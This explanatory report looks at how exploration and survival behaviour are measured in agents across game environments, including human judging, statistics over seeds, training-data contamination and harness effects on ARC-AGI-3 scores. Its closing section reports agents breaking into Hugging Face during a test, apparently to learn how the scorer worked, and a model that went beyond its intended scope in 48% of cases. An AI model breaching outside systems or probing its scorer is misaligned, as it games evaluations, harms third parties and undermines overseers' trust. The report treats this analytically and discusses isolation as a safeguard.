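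The percentages are also hard to interpret when they are low. Across 14 models without extra training, the routines raised average progress only from 0.69% to 1.98%, but average depth rose from 1.19 to 2.88, so the models went from rarely leaving the first level to usually getting beyond it. Some of this progress reflects the game knowledge of the programmers who wrote the routines.

Asking a model what it knows about danger is a poor substitute for watching it play. Paglieri and colleagues asked models five questions about NetHack, such as whether eating rotten food has consequences. GPT-4o answered that question correctly and said it should avoid such food, but it often died from eating it during play. The models tested are from 2024, and newer ones may act on their knowledge more reliably.

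### Human judges

Some goals, such as building a house in Minecraft, are easy to recognise but hard to define, so the MineRL BASALT competition used human judges. Its four tasks were finding a cave, making a waterfall, building an animal pen and building a house, according to *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes the 2022 competition, which supplied no reward function for these tasks. The organisers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to compare agents in pairs. One competitor's paper, *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023), adds that the judges watched videos and chose the agent that had solved the task or come closer to solving it. They also rated how human-like each agent looked.

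The organisers turned these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system from online gaming that estimates each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. Beating a highly rated opponent raises the estimate more than beating a low-rated one. *BEDD* (2023), a dataset of BASALT demonstrations and judgements, argues for TrueSkill over the Elo ratings used in chess because it can handle comparisons between many algorithms.

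The ratings are only relative. If every agent piles up dirt at random, the judges will still prefer some piles to others, and one agent will come first. The organisers would also need to ask the judges directly whether any agent built a house.

Judges also see the result without knowing where the agent's skill came from. The winning team in 2022 used scripts based on its own knowledge of the tasks, while the runner-up searched a collection of human demonstrations for situations like the current one. As with the hand-written NetHack bots, these teams' success is not evidence of exploration. Judging by human-likeness could also count against an agent that had discovered an effective but strange way to do a task.

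Evaluators must also choose how to combine the ratings across tasks. The table shows the organisers' normalised ratings for the top three teams of 2021. The last column is the median, calculated here for comparison.

| Team | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| obsidian | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
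| NotYourRL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

KAIROS won because the organisers ranked teams by their average score. It had an excellent score on the waterfall task but scored below zero on two of the four tasks. Ranking by the median would have put it last of these three teams. Neither method is wrong, but the median favours a team that does fairly well at most tasks over a specialist like KAIROS.

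Stooke and colleagues faced the same problem in XLand, which has a vast number of tasks, some much harder than others. They divided an agent's score on each task by an estimate of the best score that trained agents could get on it, then compared agents by percentiles of these normalised scores instead of by the average alone. An agent that scores 100% on six tasks out of ten and 0% on the rest has the same 60% average as an agent that scores 60% on all ten, but the 10th percentile is 0% for the first agent and 60% for the second.

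Percentiles show whether an agent can do at least something in most worlds, which matters if the aim is general ability. But they depend on the mix of tasks, so adding a hundred easy ones would raise most agents' results. An unchanged agent's normalised scores can also fall when someone trains a better agent.

### Similarity to human play

Researchers can also compare agents with people who played the same game. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) used this comparison to test whether measures of curiosity capture aspects of human play that the game's reward misses.

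The researchers recorded seven agents playing Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge. One did nothing, one acted at random, and one was a PPO agent trained on the game's points. The other four used random network distillation or the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, each with and without points. The fourth environment was Treechop, a Minecraft task in which a player with an axe is rewarded for collecting wood. Minecraft runs more slowly, so the researchers used shorter recordings there and left out the two Intrinsic Curiosity Module agents. In total, they recorded 2.1 billion steps across 26 pairs of agent and environment.

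To make the images countable, Matusch and colleagues shrank each one to 8 by 8 grey pixels with four levels of brightness. Images that looked identical at this size counted as the same image. They then calculated four measures for each pair, in addition to the average task reward:

- Human similarity is the number of different images that both the agent and the human players saw, divided by the number that either saw. If people saw 100 images, the agent saw 300, and 50 were the same, the similarity is 50/350, or about 14%.
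- Input entropy measures how widely and evenly the agent spread its time over different images. An agent that sees only one image has an entropy of 0, and one that sees 1,000 images equally often has an entropy of ln 1000, or about 6.9.
- Information gain measures how much the recording would teach a learner that began with no idea which image follows which action.
- Empowerment here counts only the influence that the agent actually used, not all the influence it could have had.

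Matusch and colleagues calculated these measures afterwards from recordings of the agents, so they could compare the measures without training a new agent to optimise each one.

The table gives the correlations. A value of 1 means two measures rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. In the last three columns, each cell gives the correlation with task reward, then with human similarity.

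| Environment | Task reward with human similarity | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 pairs | 0.67 | 0.54, 0.89 | 0.49, 0.79 | 0.41, 0.66 |
| Breakout | 0.74 | 0.85, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.83 | 0.48, 0.93 |
| Seaquest | 0.37 | 0.28, 0.89 | 0.22, 0.90 | 0.61, 0.44 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.69 | 0.19, 0.83 | 0.03, 0.65 | 0.00, 0.56 |
| Minecraft Treechop | 0.96 | 0.98, 0.89 | 0.91, 0.78 | 0.59, 0.74 |

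Over all the pairs, input entropy and information gain correlated more strongly with human similarity than task reward did. Matusch and colleagues concluded that intrinsic objectives are better than task rewards for designing agents that behave like people. The evidence is weaker for empowerment, whose correlation with human similarity (0.66) was about the same as that of task reward (0.67). Input entropy and information gain also correlated at 0.95 with each other, so each adds little evidence beyond the other. Their correlations with empowerment were lower, at 0.66 and 0.55 respectively.

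Each Atari game has only seven agents, and one of them does nothing. It scores at or near the bottom on every measure, which pushes most of the correlations up. In Montezuma's Revenge, going by the values in the paper's appendix, leaving it out reduces the correlation between input entropy and human similarity from 0.83 to about 0.05, while the correlation between task reward and human similarity rises from 0.69 to about 0.96. In Breakout and Seaquest, input entropy remains the better guide to human similarity. Six agents are too few to prove that task reward is the better guide in Montezuma's Revenge, but the main finding clearly depends a good deal on the inactive agent.

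Minecraft is the only one of the four worlds that resembles an open-ended sandbox, and there task reward, given for chopping wood, had the highest correlation with human similarity, at 0.96. This correlation mostly reflects the difference between one agent that did nothing and the other four, which had nearly the same reward, between 0.0011 and 0.0013 per step, and nearly the same human similarity. It is therefore weak evidence that wood-chopping is a good guide to human behaviour. The random agent earned as much reward as PPO, which suggests that PPO had barely learned the task.

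The random agent also had the highest input entropy in Minecraft. Matusch and colleagues explain that moving the camera at random produces many different images. Of the four active agents, the one most similar to human players had the lowest input entropy. In a three-dimensional world, high input entropy may only mean that the agent keeps looking around.

Another problem is that the small images preserve large features, such as the position of the ball in Breakout, but could easily lose a new tool or a distant enemy. In Minecraft, a slight turn of the camera can change the image even when the player is doing the same thing. The most human-like Minecraft agent had a similarity of only 0.00004, meaning it shared about one image in 25,000 with the human players. Matusch and colleagues suggest using neural networks to group images by meaning instead. They also point out that the human dataset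 is fairly small, and that nobody knows what instructions the players received.

The results also depended on how the measures were defined. The correlation between task reward and human similarity fell from 0.67 to 0.26 when the researchers used another standard way of comparing the agents' images with the human ones. The correlation between information gain and human similarity went from 0.79 to −0.36 when they counted every repetition of a transition, rather than counting each transition once as in the table. Counting each transition once makes sense in these worlds because they are nearly deterministic, so an agent can usually learn a transition from seeing it once. In a world with more randomness, repetition would teach the agent something, and this reason would no longer apply.

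### Studying agents like animals

All these measures reduce behaviour to a few numbers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recorded behaviour in more detail in ForageWorld, their modified version of Craftax, and analysed the records with methods from animal research.

Each episode takes place in a new arena of 96 by 96 squares, of which the agent can see 9 by 11 at a time. The agent gets hungry, thirsty and tired. It can drink from lakes, which never run dry. It eats cows, which appear only in certain places, and if it uses up the food in one place it has to look elsewhere. Predators appear near the food and chase the agent when they see it. The agent can sleep only when its energy is below half, and it cannot move while asleep. An episode can last 100,000 steps, but even good agents usually die before then.

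The reward at each step is

r = 0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

The sign is 1 when the level is above 5, −1 when it is below 5, and 0 when it is exactly 5. An agent with all four levels above 5 gets 0.5 per step, and each level that falls below 5 lowers this by 0.2, down to −0.3 when all four are below. The paper states that the reward is positive only when all four levels are high enough, but the formula still gives 0.1 when two levels are above 5 and two are below. The reward gives no credit for visiting new places, so exploring increases it only by helping the agent find food, water or safety.

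Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained PPO agents with memory for 3 billion steps and then tested them in new arenas without further learning. They recorded more than 30 variables at every step, including the agent's position, its bodily levels, the number of predators in view and the state of its memory network.

The recorded paths showed that the agents first walked in widening loops around their starting point, then began to return directly to places where they had found food. They kept exploring after that, and the most successful agents had covered most of the arena by the end. The researchers compare the loops with those of ants and bees searching for their nest or leaving it for the first time. This comparison is based on how the paths look, so it is suggestive at best.

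A computer program also sorted the agents' movements into short-, medium- and long-range travel by step length and turning angle. Short-range movement was common near food, and medium-range movement often occurred when predators were present. This classification helps researchers study survival behaviour because it shows an agent reacting to danger before it gets hurt.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to 7,978 decisions about which food patch to return to, predicting each choice from what had happened at the patch before. Agents were more likely to return to patches they had visited recently or where they had seen more cows, and these were by far the strongest effects. They were somewhat less likely to return where they had met more predators. The effect of time spent at a patch is unclear, because it is described as positive in one of the paper's figures but is negative in the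 full results. The model explains only a modest part of the agents' choices. It can show that an agent avoids places with predators, but not whether the agent would give up good food to do so.

The researchers trained a simple program to work out the agent's position from the state of its memory network. The program did better than chance for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future, which they interpret as a sign of memory and planning. But they had also trained these agents to report their position relative to the starting point, and without that extra training, the program's accuracy fell to chance. So the experiment doesn't show that the need to find food is enough to make agents form an internal map of their position.

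The future positions are also weak evidence of planning. An agent near the edge of the arena has few places to go except back towards the middle, so its present position partly predicts where it will be later. Agents without a memory network got stuck in small loops and died much sooner, which is better evidence for memory.

### Similar rewards, different behaviour

Simmons-Edler and colleagues mainly argue that reward curves, which plot an agent's reward over training, can miss important differences. In their clearest example, they limited the agent's vision, which normally covers all directions, to what was ahead. Agents with this limited view learned faster at first and ended up with a similar reward. They also travelled far from their starting point earlier in training and searched nearby areas more thoroughly.

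However, the detailed records for these agents stop halfway through training, while the rewards are most alike at the end, so the two groups may have ended up behaving the same way. The example shows that the agents behaved differently earlier in training before reaching a similar reward. This is somewhat weaker than the paper's claim that their final performance "conceals major behavioral differences".

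Reward curves also showed only part of a change in behaviour during training. Early on, the ordinary agents stayed near the start for long periods, which the researchers call a "fishing" strategy. About 20,000 rounds into training, they began to travel much further, balance food against water, and make more tools. According to the paper's list of settings, 20,000 is also when the researchers began removing network connections in agents they wanted to make sparser, so it would be useful to see whether agents that kept all their connections show the same shift.

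A third comparison tested whether ForageWorld agents, which make swords and can kill predators, survive by fighting. The researchers trained a version that could not harm predators, and it moved in much the same way and survived about as long. This suggests that the agents survive mainly by avoiding predators. Watching the original agents could not have settled the question, because they both fought and avoided predators.

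### Choosing a measure

Success rates for each achievement are probably the most useful measure of exploration, provided that the agent received no reward for the achievements and its rates are compared with a random agent's. They show what the agent discovered, whereas an entropy measure may only reflect how often it moved the camera. The achievements should cover the behaviour being studied. Crafter's 22 achievements include placing a stone but not building a bridge, so an agent that worked out how to cross a lake by laying stones would be credited only with placing a stone.

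To measure survival behaviour, researchers need to record what happens over time. They can start with how long an agent lives, but an agent can live long by fleeing danger, fighting it off or never leaving its shelter. Records of paths, bodily levels and nearby predators help to distinguish these strategies. Altering the world, as with the harmless swords, can test what keeps the agent alive. Researchers also need to record what the agent gave up, for instance by reporting its discoveries alongside its deaths.

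Researchers still have to decide what to record. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could not log the exact positions of all the trees, rocks and lakes, so they could say little about whether their agents used landmarks to navigate. They also chose to treat half-full as enough food. Other researchers may disagree with such decisions, but they need the original recordings to check how much the decisions matter. Matusch and colleagues released their recordings, which total about 9 terabytes.

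## Comparing and trusting results from less structured environments

One agent may do better than another for reasons unrelated to how it explores or protects itself. It may have been lucky, run on a better harness, or included a language model trained on text about the environment. It may also have raised its score by acting on something outside the environment. All of this can happen in arcade games too, but it is harder to rule out in an open-ended sandbox.

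### Luck and the number of runs

Training the same agent twice usually gives different results, because its network starts from random values and the agent encounters different events each time. Researchers therefore repeat the training with several random seeds and report the average. In the Crafter and Craftax studies, they typically used five or ten seeds.

Suppose five runs of one method reach 10%, 14%, 15%, 17% and 24% of the maximum reward. The mean is 16% and the standard deviation s is about 5.1 points. If such results are roughly normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the method's true average is

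mean ± t · s/√n

where n is the number of runs and t comes from a standard statistical table. For five runs t is 2.78, so the interval is 16 ± 6.4, or from 9.6% to 22.4%. A rival method that averaged 20% might be no better. The table gives the margin for other numbers of runs with the same spread.

| Runs | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±12.8 |
| 5 | ±6.4 |
| 10 | ±3.7 |
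| 20 | ±2.4 |
| 100 | ±1.0 |

Once there are more than a few runs, halving the margin of error requires about four times as many, which takes a lot of computation in a large world. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* first tests its idea on a choice between ten levers with unknown payouts, using 256 runs of 1,000 choices each. In Craftax, it uses five runs of a billion steps each.

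Generated worlds add a second kind of luck, since an agent may get test maps with iron near the start. Testing on more maps reduces this luck but not the luck in training. The PPO agent that found diamonds in 35.0% of 10,000 test episodes has a margin of error of only about 0.9 points, but this applies only to that one trained agent. Another agent trained the same way with a different seed might do much better or worse.

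When comparing methods, a run of 100,000 steps is closer to one independent observation than to 100,000, because what happens early in a run can affect the rest of it. In a Minecraft world that never restarts, for example, finding iron early affects what the agent does for hours afterwards.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that, on a set of 26 Atari games, conclusions based on single average scores could differ substantially from those of a fuller analysis. One of their remedies is the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. If eight runs score 0, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 40, the ordinary mean is 8, which is higher than seven of the eight scores, while the interquartile mean is 4.

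Another remedy is the bootstrap interval. A program repeatedly draws a new set of runs at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and calculates the average of each set. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of these averages form the interval. For the five runs above, this gives roughly 12% to 20%. This interval is narrower than the first because the bootstrap can only reuse the five results it has, so it tends to understate the uncertainty.

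Agarwal and colleagues reduce this problem by pooling many games, so that five runs on each of 26 games give 130 results. This isn't possible with a single sandbox. Crafter's 22 achievement rates can't be treated as results from 22 separate games, because an agent that learns to stay alive longer will improve many of them at once.

The interquartile mean can discard rare successes, which matter in research on exploration. It drops the run that scored 40, which may be the only one that found diamonds. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, which keeps rare successes visible.

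The number of runs a researcher needs depends on the claim. One run is enough to show that an agent can build a bridge without being told to, and unexpected behavior like this is a large part of why people use sandboxes. Showing that one agent builds bridges more often than another takes many runs, which are usually more practical in a smaller world.

### What a language model already knows

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early Minecraft agent built on a language model, GPT-4. The model proposed a task based on the agent's inventory and surroundings, wrote a short program to carry it out, and corrected the program if it failed. Voyager saved working programs in a library for later use. It found 3.3 times as many different items as the other language model agents tested and reached the diamond stage of toolmaking, without further training of GPT-4.

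The agent still had to find iron and diamonds in a new world, but GPT-4 had almost certainly read guides to Minecraft, so it would have known that you need wood to make a table and a table to make a pickaxe. Replacing GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random one cut the number of items the agent found by 93%. The order of tasks therefore mattered a great deal, and GPT-4 could have learned much of it from reading.

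To separate what an agent learned by reading about Minecraft from what it learned by exploring, a researcher could change the recipes, so that a pickaxe needs sand and wool, and run the same agent in both versions. The drop in progress would give only a rough idea of how much the agent relied on what it had read, because that knowledge could also mislead it in the changed version. An agent that keeps cutting down trees, as guides to the original game recommend, may do worse than one that knows nothing about the game.

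Games released after a model's training avoid this problem but may resemble older ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data cutoff. The game is a sequel, so knowledge of the original probably helped.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI competitions, made 135 new games for *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and has at most seven kinds of action. Nobody tells it the rules or how to win. Otherwise these are constrained games, with levels to complete and a score for completing them efficiently.

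The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects, and conventions such as green for "go". They also compared the games in pairs, looking for a single program that could solve both. They considered two games too similar if that program was no more than half as long as the two separate solutions combined.

ARC Prize keeps 110 of the games private because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had very probably seen its earlier puzzles in training. While solving one of those puzzles, the model identified colours by ARC's code numbers, although the prompt had not explained them.

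Companies can't train on games that are kept private, but they can still train on similar ones. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed this model after the format had become public. It compares this result with the model's performance on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

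In a Witness puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it needed hardly any exploration. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on games of this type, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Results on individual games could also be partly luck.

Making unfamiliar games is expensive. ARC Prize set up its own game studio and had 486 people test 414 candidate games. It also ran up to a million random moves in a game to check that an agent could not pass the later levels by luck. An altered Minecraft would be much harder to check because its world is so large. Li and colleagues say that methods for checking that an environment works correctly are well established, but that there is much less research on judging its variety, complexity and realism.

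### How the harness changed the scores on ARC-AGI-3

An agent's score for each ARC-AGI-3 level is (h/a)², where h is a human baseline for the number of actions and a is the number the agent took. If people need 10 actions and the agent needs 100, it gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more.

No frontier model reached 1% when the games came out in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. In the April version of ARC Prize's paper, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% and Gemini had 0.40%. By then, ARC Prize had changed the human baseline from the second-best player to a more typical one. If this raises the baseline for a level from 10 to 15 actions, the score of an agent that takes 50 actions rises from 4% to 9%. The new rules, perhaps together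 with new runs, changed which model came first.

By September, the scores were far higher and depended heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness, used for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter uses features that the model's maker designed for that model. For Astra, the adapter preserves hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets long. The table gives scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

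| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. ARC Prize did not test the adapter's two features separately. But with reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the adapter's handling of the history may explain much of the gain in the last row.

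Astra's results in the standard column are also odd, because it did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning, and nearly as well as with medium. ARC Prize gives no margins of error, so this could be chance. Repeating the runs would help to check, but each run cost between about $17,000 and $50,000.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the 25 public games, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained its reasoning and summarised long histories. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A model can explore a game well and still fail if it loses the information it gathered, much as agents without memory did worse in Craftax.

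People soon compared scores that were not comparable. TNW admits that its coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. Those two scores come from different harnesses, and the 38.3% comes from the public games, which are easier than the private ones that ARC Prize uses for official scores.

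A team at Duke University designed a harness with three public games in mind. Its results in two other games were mixed. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of TR87, but the score stayed at 0% in BP35. The harness therefore seems to have carried over to some games and not to others, whereas ARC Prize concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games.

Results on public games can also mislead developers. ARC Prize reports that one competition entrant found they did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. The entrant's best run had all the extra components switched off.

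François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, has proposed rejecting harnesses built for the benchmark but accepting general settings available to all users, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes both the standard harness and the adapter. Reporting both is better than choosing one, because even the standard harness favours models that are good at deciding what to write down.

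*ARC Prize 2026*, a short news article (Faisal, 2026), reports that the gap remained in December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with its adapter and 49.8% without it. The two models' scores are almost equal with adapters but about 20 points apart on the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%.

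### What new constrained games can test

ARC-AGI-3 is in some ways a better exploration test than an Atari game, because the agent has no score to guide it and must discover what counts as winning. But it does learn which level it has reached, and it reads in its prompt that it is playing a game and should win. Such wording can matter, as the "game" sentence did in Masumori and Ikegami's experiments.

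The action count includes both exploring and carrying out a plan. Researchers could roughly separate the two by comparing an agent's first attempt with the shortest known solution. If the shortest known solution takes 20 actions and the agent took 35, the extra 15 were exploration and mistakes.

Agents that searched widely scored low. In a 2025 preview with three hidden games, the winning program, StochasticGoose, learned to predict which actions would change the screen and scored 12.58%. The runner-up built a map of the screens it had seen, a little like Go-Explore's archive, and scored 6.71%. Astra instead wrote compact rules for how each game worked and used them to plan. At maximum reasoning effort with the adapter, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

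ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, but a game qualified if two out of ten people completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra's result therefore doesn't mean that it beat people who all found the games easy.

The games are also deterministic and closed-ended, as ARC Prize acknowledges. They can test how quickly an agent works out a small, unfamiliar world, which Atari games no longer do very well, but not what it would do with no level to complete or how much danger it would accept to see something new. They also don't stay difficult for long. The best score on the standard harness rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months, so anyone who relies on such games has to keep making new ones.

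### Acting outside the intended world

Sometimes an agent raises its score by exploiting something the designers never meant to include. The mildest case is a bug inside the game, such as the one that let Go-Explore collect gems forever. ARC-AGI-3 limits how much a bug can raise a score by capping an agent's efficiency at 1.15 times the human baseline. If people need 20 actions and an agent finds a trick that takes two, the agent is ten times as efficient. Because the scoring squares efficiency, without the cap that level would score 100 times the human baseline and outweigh the other levels.

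This limit also reduces the credit for a brilliant solution that breaks no rules. Bugs are even harder to tell from discoveries in an open-ended sandbox, since the designers may not have intended any particular solution. If an agent finds a strange way to cross a lake, it is better to keep the recording and report the results both with and without that run than to ban the method in advance.

Misbehaviour during a test is more serious when the agent acts on real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

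Such a run provides little evidence about how an agent explores the intended world. It is also poor evidence of self-preservation, because an agent that interferes with a scorer may only be pursuing a higher score.

OpenAI later built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. The announcement doesn't give the number of cases. OpenAI also designed the test after a known incident, so the 0% score is weak evidence that Astra would stay within its scope in other situations.

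Restricting what an agent can do outside its environment is more dependable than trusting it to stay inside. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, a model can only make game moves and write notes to itself. In a separate test, Astra could write and run its own code on an isolated test machine. For one maze game, it wrote programs to find routes, handle fights and predict patrol movements. ARC Prize saw no evidence that it tried to break out. With the extra tools, Astra showed abilities that the standard harness would have hidden, but the experimenters also had more to monitor.

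Running Crafter or Minecraft on an isolated test machine takes away almost none of the agent's freedom, because the whole world can run there. The scorer can run on another machine that the agent cannot reach. Isolation has much greater drawbacks when an agent needs real websites or other people's software, because the experimenter has to build copies. Li and colleagues note that building simulated environments by hand takes a lot of work and covers only a limited range of situations. An agent in such a copy can do less harm, but has fewer chances to do something the experimenter did not expect.
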